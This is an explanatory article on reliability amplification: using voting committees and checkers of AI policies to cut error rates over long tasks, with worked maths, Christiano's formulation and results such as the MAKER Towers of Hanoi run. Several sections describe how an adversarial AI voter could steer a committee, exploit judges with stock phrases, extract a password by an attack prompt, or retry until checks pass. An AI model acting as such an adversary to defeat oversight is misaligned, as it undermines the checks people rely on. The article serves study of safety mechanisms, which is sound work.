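# Reliability amplification for policies that act over many steps, when some of the agents may be adversarial

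## What reliability amplification is and what it assumes

Reliability amplification means combining several copies of a decision-making system, usually by having them vote, so that the combination fails less often than one copy would. It is needed because small error rates add up over many decisions. Suppose a system gets a decision wrong 1% of the time, and a task requires ten correct decisions. The chance of success is 0.99^10, about 0.904, so the task fails 9.6% of the time. With a hundred decisions, it fails 63% of the time. To bring the hundred-decision task back to a 1% failure rate, the system would have to make only about one error in ten thousand decisions.

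Those figures assume that the errors are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one error is still at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 10% for the ten decisions. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same bound to a system that generates several candidate actions at each point and then selects one. If a task takes at most L steps, and the chance of a bad selection is at most δ/L at every state the system actually reaches, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 1−δ, even if the errors depend on what came before. The condition is demanding because it must hold at every state reached, and an odd choice early on can lead to an unfamiliar state where the 1% figure no longer holds.

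A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps everything observed so far to the next action. Each decision is a step, and the whole sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory. A language model that operates a computer is a policy because it chooses each action, such as a click, based on the screen and its own history. A committee is the set of copies of a model, or of different models, whose outputs the system combines, and each member is a voter. A benign policy is one that does not try to cause harm on any input, though it can still make mistakes, such as misplacing a decimal point.

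### Christiano's formulation

In October 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem roughly as follows. Given a distribution over policies that is ε-close to a benign policy, with ε much smaller than 1, can we use it to build a new distribution that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε?

"ε-close" refers to total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If our distribution is within ε of a benign one, the two overlap in at least 1−ε of their probability, and everything in the overlap is benign because the benign distribution contains nothing else. So a policy drawn from our distribution is benign with probability at least 1−ε. We know nothing about the policies outside the overlap, so the cautious choice is to treat them as adversarial. For ε = 0.01, this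 is like drawing from a hundred unlabeled policies, of which ninety-nine are benign and one is out to cause harm.

The risk depends on how often we draw from the bag. If we draw one policy and let it run the whole trajectory, the chance of a bad run is 1%, regardless of the trajectory's length. If we draw again at each of ten steps, 9.6% of runs include a bad policy, but that policy usually controls only one step. Which is worse depends on how much lasting damage one step can do.

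The words "similar capability" are there because the problem is trivial without them: a system that never does anything is perfectly benign. In return, Christiano is generous about resources. The new policy may call on any number of copies of the old one, and where the old one answers in a second, the new one might take a day. (Christiano wanted all this for a training scheme that alternates it with capability amplification, meaning the combining of copies to do harder tasks, which tends to raise the failure rate.)

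Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the definition in the comments. The scheme seemed to need an agent whose chance of failure is small on every input. If the agent usually gets a question wrong, voting makes failure more likely. For example, three copies that each fail independently 60% of the time produce a failing majority 65% of the time. Shah therefore took the failure to be a loss of motivation, specifically of "corrigibility" (roughly, the disposition to accept correction and leave people in control), that affects the whole agent regardless of its input. But he asked how such a failure would arise, since one would expect some particular input to trigger it. He also asked why there would be any chance of failure if the agent only handles inputs so small that it is safe on all of them.

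In the same discussion, a commenter doubted that three identical agents could usefully be combined. Christiano then clarified that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs. He uses "security amplification" for the separate problem of a policy that behaves well except on a small fraction of inputs.

The definition leaves Shah's question about where ε comes from mostly unanswered. One possible source is the randomness of training. If a model is trained a hundred times from different random starting points, perhaps one run produces a model with bad aims across all its behavior. A committee of separately trained models is then a few random draws from the possible outcomes of training. Samples from a single trained model, however, share all their weights, so any bad aim that training produced is present in every sample, and mostly the slips vary. Anyone who proposes to vote over samples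 from a single model should ask whether the 1% refers to training runs or to samples from one model.

### Three sources of failure

A company might use an agent to pay its invoices, with three copies voting on each payment. One copy may misread a figure. One copy may be adversarial and vote month after month to send money to a particular account. Or a supplier may print a line on an invoice that makes any copy reading it approve the payment. Each of these can lead to a wrong payment, which looks the same to the accounts department, but they call for different defences.

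Repetition works against independent errors, because two copies of a model seldom misread the same figure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is of this kind by splitting it into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between attempts. The study generally took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software repair tasks and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions, and averaging over an ensemble reduced that share. This is encouraging for long trajectories, since more copies can remove variance. But a larger share of variance doesn't mean there is less bias, which remains however many samples are taken. In the Qwen3 family, larger models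 made fewer errors on easy questions, and the errors they still made were more consistent. The models date from 2025, so the overall pattern may hold for newer models better than the exact proportions do.

An adversarial voter, a committee member that chooses its votes and proposals to cause harm, is harder to deal with because it aims its errors at the other voters. *Odds Law* (2026) explains the effect using a checker that accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. If the odds start at 99 to 1 and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds for an accepted answer are 891 to 1. But if the source of the answers searches for wrong ones that the checker will accept, the relevant α is the highest acceptance rate any wrong answer can achieve. If that is also 90%,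 the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1, however good the checker is at catching honest mistakes. In a committee, the benign voters are the checker, so their error rate on ordinary mistakes is very weak evidence of how they will do against an adversarial voter.

The adversarial voter's persistence can also help reveal it. A copy that keeps backing the same odd payee can stand out over twenty invoices when it would not over one, so the defence needs to keep a record of votes across steps. Replacing the voter with a fresh draw also helps, since 99 in 100 draws are benign.

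Neither remedy addresses the supplier, an outside adversary who does not vote but controls some of what the voters observe. All three copies may be benign in the everyday sense and still approve the payment, because they all read the same line, and a fourth copy would read it too. Christiano proposed judging security against such an adversary by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour. One early idea was to break inputs into small pieces so that no copy reads the whole dangerous text, but Christiano later concluded that this could not work on its own.

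### How the task differs from redundant computation

Engineers have long made unreliable machines more reliable by running a computation three times and taking the majority answer. This triples the amount of computation and reduces the error rate from ε to the order of ε². Christiano listed three problems with applying this method to policies.

The recipe assumes there is one correct answer that every working machine will reach. A policy often has several acceptable actions, so three benign agents may each propose a different good one and then have to agree on which to take. In Christiano's basic scheme, three agents talk, each proposes an action, and they hold an approval vote. Over a sequence of actions, the agents also have to agree on the plan behind each action. Otherwise, if the agent whose proposal won fails, the other two won't be able to carry on.

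The other two differences are about the voters themselves: how evenly matched they are, and how much time voting leaves them.

#### Balanced abilities

A bad policy might be cleverer than the policies it works with, whereas a faulty processor is no cleverer than its neighbours. Christiano's extreme case is a bag that holds friendly humans and, with probability ε, a malicious superintelligence. If a committee consists of two of the humans and the superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably dominate the discussion even though it is outnumbered.

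Less extreme cases go wrong too. Suppose the two benign voters each make a proposal, and 1% of such proposals contain a flaw too subtle for either of them to notice. An adversarial voter of the same ability can't see the flaw either, so its casting vote doesn't favour the flawed proposal, and the committee's rate of subtle failures stays at 1%. A more capable adversary sees the flaw and votes for the flawed proposal whenever there is one, which raises the rate to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The benign voters can't prevent this, because by assumption the two proposals look equally good to them.

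The scheme can tolerate a doubling, but it fails if an adversary can write a harmful proposal that the others judge the best of the three. One bad voter is then enough to cause a failure. With ε = 0.01, a committee of three contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%, so voting nearly triples the failure rate it was meant to cut.

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measurement. In its panels, two copies of one language model and one copy of another answered maths problems separately, read each other's full responses, and revised their answers. In the adversarial condition, the single copy was instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer. The paper reports corruption, the rate at which initially correct models switch to a wrong answer, relative to a panel of three copies of the same model with no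 adversary. When the adversary was the weaker model at the task, it added an average of 0.36 points of corruption in the first exchange over three pairings. When it was the stronger model, it added an average of 10.16 points over six pairings, and 24.6 in the worst of them.

The results so far are what one would expect from Christiano's assumption, but two others from the same work fit it less well. On multi-step reading questions, a weaker adversary had little effect in the first exchange, but after four rounds accuracy was 4.5 points below that of the adversary-free panel. An adversary that was a copy of the same model as the other two agents, and so equal to them in ability, immediately added 8.47 points of corruption and had lowered accuracy by 9.5 points by the fourth round. Christiano hoped that benign voters could hold off an equally capable adversary by preferring the better action,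 but these models, at least, were not good at it. The adversary was also following a fixed instruction to defend one wrong answer, and one that adapted its arguments to its audience would presumably do more damage. However, the panels settled questions by consensus in debate and had no step at which voters approved or rejected proposed actions, so the results are stronger evidence about debate than about voting.

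Discussion can do harm even when no agent is adversarial. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates between models of unequal ability and found that accuracy could fall as the debate went on, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often dropped correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning, and favoured agreement over challenging a flaw. If agents discuss a question before voting, it helps to record each one's answer beforehand, at least to see how the discussion changes their answers.

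#### Less time to think

Under a fixed budget, each policy in a committee has less time to think about the action, because it also has to read and criticise the other proposals and defend its own. Triple redundancy does not reduce each machine's own computation in this way. Christiano did not know whether the gain from voting would make up for the lost time.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares N votes with one agent that thinks N times as long, for a single step. Both options have an error floor. The single agent's error rate levels off above zero however long it thinks, and voting still fails when most of the copies fail together, however many votes we take. With enough votes, voting is better if its floor is the lower of the two. In the paper's example, each copy fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between copies is 0.12. If the correlation comes from occasional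 shared failures that hit every copy at once, the voting floor is about 0.7%; if we know nothing about its source, the floor could be as high as 3.1%. Under the shared-failure assumption, three votes give an error rate of about 1.4%, so a single agent thinking three times as long is better only if its error rate is below that. The calculation favors voting by ignoring the overhead of discussion, though it also leaves out adversaries, which favors the single agent.

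On some tasks, voting over short attempts fails because a short attempt gives a voter no information about the answer. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model is given a jumbled list of the links in two separate chains and must decide which of two endpoints lies on the same chain as a starting point. In the paper's simplified model of reasoning, each unit of thought looks up the neighbours of one point. For chains of length 50, finding the answer with certainty takes 49 look-ups, and an attempt with 24 or fewer is right exactly half the time. Voting over such attempts doesn't help, because voting can only amplify an advantage over chance. In the paper's experiments with reasoning models, majority voting was also ineffective below a certain length of reasoning.

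Reasoning also seems to be a better use of tokens than voting on long sequences of dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests Google's Gemma 3 on long step-by-step execution. With the same number of tokens, the model either reasoned before answering each turn, or answered many times without reasoning and took the majority answer. Voting helped only marginally, far less than reasoning did. The result depends on the task, since others have found parallel sampling highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions. Gemma 3 is also small by current standards.

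Adding a voter to a committee is generally worthwhile only once each voter has enough time to do better than chance at the step and to judge the other proposals. Christiano's setting allows a day to replace a second's work, which is enough time to do this and still add voters. An agent that must answer a customer in ten seconds may not have time for both.

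## How many votes a single decision needs

Suppose that every voter has enough time, that each one fails with probability ε, and that one voter's failure makes another's no more likely. Three voters answer a question with a single right answer, and the committee goes with the majority. It fails if exactly two voters fail or if all three do. Any of three pairs can fail, each with probability ε²(1−ε), and all three fail with probability ε³, so the committee's failure rate is

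3ε²(1−ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If each voter fails independently with probability ε = 1%, a majority of three voters fails in 0.0298% of decisions, or about one in 3,400. For any odd number n of voters, the majority's failure rate is the sum of C(n,k) ε^k (1−ε)^(n−k) over every k from (n+1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters fail. With five voters, the rate falls to 0.00099%, or about one in 100,000.

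| One voter's failure rate | Three voters | Five voters | Seven voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |

The table illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two alternatives, where voters are right or wrong independently of one another and each has the same chance p, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with every added pair of voters and tends to one, because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near p. If p is below one half, the share still settles near p, so the majority's chance of being right tends to zero.

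The p that matters is the chance that one vote is right on the particular question being decided. A model that is right 80% of the time on average might be right 95% of the time on most questions and 5% of the time on the rest. Voting raises accuracy to nearly 100% on the first group and lowers it to nearly zero on the second, so the average rises only to 83%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, on questions with two possible answers, no number of votes can change average accuracy by more than the smaller of p and 1−p, averaged across questions. Anyone planning a committee can estimate this limit by asking one copy of the model each question twenty or thirty times. If it gives the same wrong answers each time, more votes won't help.

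Condorcet also assumed equally good voters. If one voter is right 99% of the time and two others are each right 90% of the time, their majority fails 1.18% of the time, slightly more often than the strongest voter alone (1%). The best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right. Nitzan and Paroush found it in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) analyses it. In this example the rule follows the strongest voter, whose odds of 99 to 1 exceed the other two's combined odds of 81 to 1. When some voters may be adversarial, I would be wary of weights based on a track record, since an adversary can behave well until its vote carries a lot of weight and then misuse it.

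### When the counting can fail

The formulas so far assume that somebody counts the votes correctly. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from January 1952 that appeared in print in 1956 and founded the study of reliable machines made from unreliable parts. Von Neumann fed the same data to three copies of a machine and sent their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that returns whatever most of its inputs agree on. If the organ itself fails with probability c, the output is wrong with probability

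c + (1−2c)(3ε² − 2ε³).

With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the failure rate is 0.13%, and about three quarters of it comes from counting the votes. With c = 1%, the failure rate is 1.03%, so using three copies is no better than using one. The output can't be more reliable than the component that counts the votes.

Repeating the triplication doesn't remove this floor. If c is below one sixth, the error settles a little above c (an organ that fails 8% of the time gives a final error of about 10%). If c is one sixth or more, the error approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss. Von Neumann's rigorous version of the construction needed c below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra layer of depth, which he called impractical in the lectures. He instead carried every message on a large bundle of lines and took the value on most of them as the message. That works inside a machine, but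 a decision such as whether to pay an invoice needs a single answer, so something has to read the bundle at the end.

In a committee of language models, ordinary code can count identical answers, which makes c close to zero. But the answers are often free text, and the system then uses another model as the majority organ, to decide which answers match or to pick the best. If that model comes from the same distribution as the voters, c is about ε, and the committee is no safer than one copy.

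### Many options

With more than two options, the committee can take the plurality, the option with the most votes, so the right answer can win with less than half of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Goodin proved in 2001 that the plurality choice of independent, identical voters converges on the right answer as the number of voters grows, so long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer.

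The speed depends on the margin γ, the probability of the right answer minus that of the commonest wrong one. Pick one wrong option and score each vote +1 if it goes to the right answer, −1 if it goes to that wrong option, and 0 otherwise. The average score is at least γ, and the wrong option can draw level or win only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, puts the chance of that at no more than e^(−nγ²/2) for n votes. Adding up over the m−1 wrong options gives a failure rate of at most (m−1)e^(−nγ²/2), the form in which *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves it. To bring failure below a target δ, it is therefore enough to take

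n = (2/γ²) · ln((m−1)/δ)

votes. Halving the margin quadruples the bill, while a much stricter target costs little: going from δ = 1% to 0.01% with four options raises the number by a factor of 1.8.

For example, suppose the right answer has probability 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. The formula gives 286 votes for a 1% failure rate. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) uses a sharper exponent that lowers this to 164, and a normal approximation suggests that about 100 are enough. The bounds are even looser for small committees of accurate voters. For three voters who are each right 99% of the time on a two-way question, the simple bound on the failure rate is 24%, while the true rate is 0.03%, so the exact sum is a better choice there. The order of growth is unavoidable on some tasks, however. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao,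 Guo and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks on which any method that samples answers without learning whether they are correct needs on the order of 1/γ² times log(1/δ) calls per decision, and more as the chain of decisions lengthens.

A committee's accuracy depends on how the wrong votes are distributed as well as on how accurate each voter is. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) calculates this for three votes. If each voter is right 40% of the time and all the errors land on one wrong answer, the committee is right 35% of the time, worse than a single voter. If the errors split evenly between two wrong answers and the committee breaks ties at random, it is right 42% of the time. If no two voters ever make the same mistake, it is right just under 50% of the time. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) proves that the first and last cases give the true limits on the committee's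 accuracy when a log records only whether each answer was right. A log should therefore keep the answers themselves. On an invoice, misread digits scatter over many wrong amounts, but the habit of paying the total before a discount produces the same wrong amount every time, so that amount can win a vote.

When the most common answer is wrong, more votes make an error more likely. Trying several numbers of votes and keeping the best also makes the error rate look lower than it is. In Li and Long's tests on mathematics problems, ordinary 95% error bars around the best-looking setting fell below the true error rate in up to 22.5% of random splits of the data. Their corrected method avoids this problem, but it needs 4,076 labelled examples to estimate a 2% error rate to within a factor of two when choosing among four settings. By the same formula, confirming that three voters fail only 0.03%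 of the time would take roughly 400,000 examples. Few people will run that test, so in practice the small numbers in the table above depend on the assumption of independence.

### Christiano's three-agent vote

Majority and plurality votes need benign voters to choose the same answer. Christiano's protocol for a single decision relaxes this requirement by letting voters approve each other's answers. Three agents drawn from the given distribution talk, and each proposes an action. Each agent may then approve any number of the three proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

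If all three agents are benign, so is the action. If two or more are adversarial, assume the committee is lost. That happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03% at ε = 1%. Exactly one agent is adversarial with probability 3ε(1−ε)², which is 2.9%, and nearly all the risk lies there. Let q be the chance that this one agent's proposal wins against two benign voters. The overall failure rate is then

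3ε(1−ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

or about 3εq when ε is small. Picking a proposal blindly gives q = 1/3 and an overall rate of about ε, so nothing is gained. Any lower q is a gain: q = 10% turns a 1% failure rate into 0.32%.

Christiano hoped that any real advantage over chance would be enough, because the scheme can be repeated with three committees in place of the three agents. If q stays the same, each round multiplies the failure rate by 3q and triples the number of copies. Cutting the rate more than a hundredfold takes four rounds and 81 copies at q = 10%, but 44 rounds and about 10²¹ copies at q = 30%. A small advantage is therefore enough in principle, but a usable scheme needs q well below a third.

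The lowest achievable q depends on how well benign voters judge a bad proposal. Suppose the two benign agents approve their own and each other's proposals, and the adversarial agent approves only its own. The benign proposals then have two approvals each and the bad one has one. Let a be the chance that a benign voter also approves the bad proposal, independently of the other benign voter. If both do, the bad proposal wins. If only one does, all three proposals tie and the bad one wins a third of the time. The bad proposal therefore wins with probability q = a² + 2a(1−a)/3.

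| Chance that a benign voter approves the bad proposal | q | Overall failure rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.24% |
| 33.6% | 26% | 0.80% |
| 41.4% | 33% | 1.0% |
| 80.6% | 75% | 2.2% |

Three of these rates are measurements reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers. A language model checking answers to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. It also rejected 16.2% of the right ones, and if benign voters reject each other's good proposals that often, the committee's failure rate rises from 0.80% to 0.89%. That is very little benefit from using three agents and a discussion. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6% of bad answers and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% after researchers added single symbols or stock opening phrases that exploit a judge's habits. An adversarial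 voter would look for such tricks. These models are old now, and judging a proposed action differs from marking mathematics, so the rates may not carry over. Their range still suggests measuring *a* for the voters in question, on proposals written to deceive them, before trusting the vote.

When three benign agents approve one another's proposals, each proposal gets three approvals. In this simple model, a tie at two approvals each arises only when an adversarial proposal has fooled one voter. If the committee abstains on such ties and hands the decision to a person, q falls to a², or from 7% to 1% at a = 10%. In practice, benign voters also reject good proposals when several actions are acceptable, so some of the ties will be false alarms.

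### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

A committee can also sample one answer, ask checkers to accept or reject it, and draw a new one if they reject it. If a check accepts right answers at rate β and wrong answers at rate α, passing it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by β/α. *Odds Law* shows that passing k independent checks multiplies the odds by (β/α)^k. In its example, the solver is right 55% of the time, β = 80%, and α = 20%. Five checks raise the odds from 1.22 to about 1,250, an error rate of 0.08%. This takes about 33 calls, including those for rejected answers. According to *Odds Law*, voting with the same solver would need about 1,400 votes to reach an error rate of 0.1%.

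The comparison favors checking because its checker is right 80% of the time and its voter only 55%. On a two-way question, voters who were right 80% of the time would reach a 0.1% error rate with 21 votes. Checking takes little work when judging an answer is easier than producing one, as it often is for a proof or a program with tests. It also works when the right answer is rare, because that answer only has to be more likely to pass than a wrong one, even if it isn't the most common. Zhao and colleagues show that if the checks are perfect, the number of samples doesn't depend on the target δ.

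Requiring all five checkers to accept an answer rejects two thirds of the right answers in the example above. A majority vote of 21 checkers of the same quality improves the odds that an accepted answer is right by almost exactly as much, and it accepts 99.9% of the right answers, so it is preferable when each new answer takes a lot of work to produce. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, bounds the error of such a majority by e^(−N/18) for N independent runs of a checker that is right at least two thirds of the time on every input, so 83 runs are enough for 1%. The checker must be this reliable on every input because if a particular wrong answer passes more often than not, repeated checking makes its acceptance more certain. Independence matters as much. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates that five checks with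 shared blind spots can leave 4.7% of accepted answers wrong, where the formula for independent checks gives 0.24%.

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested the method with six checkers and a threshold of four. In one task, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave way in 62 of 100 trials. With checking, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single response. In the other task, an attack prompt got a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 to reveal a password in 11 of 50 trials, and checking cut the rate to 3.2%. A simple estimate had predicted 2.2%, but it treated all bad responses alike, when some are more likely than others to fool the checkers and be accepted.

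Watts and Sokol also prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with compute, provided that some safe response has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They extrapolate that reaching one failure in a trillion would take 109 times the compute of a single response in the first task and 160 times in the second. I don't think those figures mean much, because they come from samples of at most 100 responses. Samples that small would almost certainly miss a bad response that turns up once in ten thousand and wins the checkers' approval. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition on approval rates when there are so many possible responses.

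Retries can raise the failure rate if the same copy, which may be adversarial, answers every time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra retries make the system less likely to run out of attempts without changing the error rate among accepted answers, provided that every attempt comes from the same distribution. Suppose that 1% of copies are adversarial and that checkers perform as they did on the password task, where requiring four approvals out of six let a bad response through about 1.25% of the time. If the system draws a fresh copy for every attempt, about 0.013% of accepted answers are bad. If it keeps asking the copy it started with, an adversarial copy can submit bad answers until one passes, and with unlimited retries the failure rate returns to 1%. With a limit of ten attempts, the rate is about 0.12%, nine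 times the rate with fresh copies.

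## Voting along a chain of dependent steps

If five voters each fail 1% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But an agent on a long task makes thousands of decisions, and each depends on the ones before it. To isolate the effect of length, suppose that every step has exactly one right action, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the task.

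On a task of 1,000 steps, one copy with a 1% error rate per step completes every step correctly with probability 0.99^1000, or about once in 23,000 attempts. If three voters take a majority vote at every step, the error rate per step falls to 0.0298% and the whole task fails about 26% of the time. With five voters, it fails about 1% of the time.

| Voters per step | 1,000 steps: chance of failure | 1,000,000 steps: chance of failure |
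|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | practically certain |
| 3 | 26% | practically certain |
| 5 | 0.98% | 99.995% |
| 7 | 0.034% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.0012% | 1.2% |

A task a thousand times longer needs only four more voters per step to keep its failure rate near 1%.

### Why the votes grow with the logarithm of the length

Let p be the chance that one vote is right, and consider one particular sequence of n votes in which more than half are wrong. If w of them are wrong, the sequence has probability p^(n−w)(1−p)^w. Since p is above one half, this is at most (p(1−p))^(n/2). There are fewer than 2^n such sequences, so the majority is wrong with probability at most

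(4p(1−p))^(n/2).

At p = 0.99 the quantity in brackets is 0.0396, so each extra pair of votes cuts the bound about 25-fold. The length of the task pushes the other way, but only by multiplication, because the chance of at least one wrong step among L steps is at most L times the chance at each. To keep the whole task's failure rate below δ, it is therefore enough to take

n = 2 ln(L/δ) / ln(1/(4p(1−p)))

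votes per step. The length L appears only inside a logarithm. At p = 0.99, a thousandfold increase in length adds 4.3 votes per step, which agrees with the table.

The logarithm's multiplier depends heavily on p. At p = 0.6, the same thousandfold increase adds about 340 votes per step, and at p = 0.5 no number of votes is enough. Making a weak voter slightly more accurate can therefore save more calls than any change in how the committee counts votes.

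*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* derives a similar law for committees that compare proposed actions instead of counting identical answers. A step can then fail because no voter proposes a right action, or because the committee picks a wrong one. If each proposal is right with probability α, all k proposals are wrong with probability (1−α)^k. If each comparison favours the right action over a wrong one with probability ½ + σ, the majority of r comparisons favours the wrong action with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). These probabilities shrink exponentially in k and r, so k and r need to grow only with the logarithm of L. However, r can still be large. By this bound, a judge that is right 60% of the time needs 576 comparisons to bring the error rate on one pair below 1 in 100,000.

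### First-to-ahead-by-k voting

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes most of them. If the first four of nine voters agree, the other five will almost never change the result. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead draw votes until one answer has k more than any other, a rule they call first-to-ahead-by-k.

Its reliability follows from a short argument. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, and take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k)(1−p)^w. Flip every vote, and the sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, with probability p^w(1−p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p/(1−p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a losing mirror image of this kind, so the right answer wins with probability

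p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k).

A voter who is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, and requiring a lead of k votes raises them to 99^k to 1. With k = 3 the odds are about 970,000 to 1, so a run of a million steps has about one error on average, and only 36% of runs have none. With k = 4 the odds are about 96 million to 1, and 99% of runs have no errors. For a 90% chance of an error-free run, the formula gives k = 3.5, which must be rounded up to 4.

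Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p−1 on average, so the rule takes about k/(2p−1) votes to reach a lead of k, which is 4.08 here. The fixed majority in the table needs nine votes per step for about the same reliability.

The formula is pessimistic when there are several wrong answers, because it counts all wrong votes as votes for the same answer. If the wrong votes are split, each wrong answer trails the right one by more. The rule can even work with p below one half, provided the right answer is still the most common.

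### A million steps without an error

In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues used this rule in a system called MAKER, which used a language model to complete more than a million dependent steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

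MAKER gives each move to a new call of the model. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and two votes count as the same only if both parts match exactly. Only the winning move and position carry over to the next prompt.

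To choose a model and k, Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rate on about 10,000 randomly chosen steps. The test was easy to score because a program can compute the right answer to each step. The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. The formula gave k = 3 for a 95% chance of a perfect run, as it does for any error rate between roughly 0.02% and 0.36%.

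MAKER also discards suspicious responses and samples again. It rejects any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, even if the intended answer is clear. About one in a thousand short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model tried to move a disk that lay under another, then kept repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

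Overlong responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it helped on steps where several votes went wrong together. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the entire run. With a lenient parser that repaired badly formatted answers and accepted long ones, there were far more such steps, and the strict rules reduced their number.

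The run finished with every move correct. Most steps needed only the minimum of three votes, and the number of steps still undecided fell exponentially with further votes.

Step 10,241 was the exception, taking 18 votes. An answer that leads by three after 18 votes can have at most ten, so at least eight votes were wrong. At an error rate of 0.36%, independent errors would produce a step like that about once in 10^15 tries. The wrong responses had misread the list of disks on one peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. They then disagreed about where to write disk 13 in the new position. Because votes had to match exactly, this split them between two answers, which helped the right answer by sparing it one larger rival. When Meyerson and colleagues drew further votes, the right answer's lead kept growing.

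The puzzle also lacked much of what makes long tasks hard. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no voter had to plan. The previous move and a short list of disks described the whole state, so a fresh copy could take over at any point without the rest of the history. Each position had one right move, so ordinary code could count the votes. Few real tasks have all of these features, and a conventional program can often solve those that do, as it can here. In a preliminary experiment with less support, gpt-4.1-mini also had to propose and vote on ways of breaking a multiplication into parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

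### The least that sampling alone can cost

Voting at each step takes on the order of Lγ⁻² log(L/δ) calls to reach a failure rate of δ on a task of L steps, where γ is again the margin of the right answer over the most common wrong one. Zhao and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, without any signal about which answers are correct, some tasks require at least this order of calls under any scheme. A scheme that uses later steps to expose earlier mistakes therefore cannot do much better in general.

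Their proof uses a tree with one fork for each step. At each fork, a hidden coin toss has fixed which branch is right, and the model picks that branch with probability (1+γ)/2. The committee may query the model any number of times before choosing a branch, but it can't go back. If it takes a wrong branch, the later forks look just like those on the right path, with votes favouring one branch by the same margin, so nothing that happens later reveals the mistake.

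The committee has to get each fork right the first time. After an average of *a* votes at a fork, the chance of a wrong choice is still at least ¼e^(−3γ²*a*), because that many votes can't reliably distinguish two coins with such similar biases. To keep the whole task's failure rate below δ, these chances must add up to no more than about 2δ. Spreading the votes evenly across the forks uses the fewest votes. Each fork can then have an error probability of order δ/L, and the task requires at least (L/4γ²) ln(L/8δ) calls in total.

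For 1,000 steps, a 1% target and voters who are right 60% of the time, this comes to 59 votes per step. The first-to-ahead rule with k = 29 meets the target with an average of 145 votes per step.

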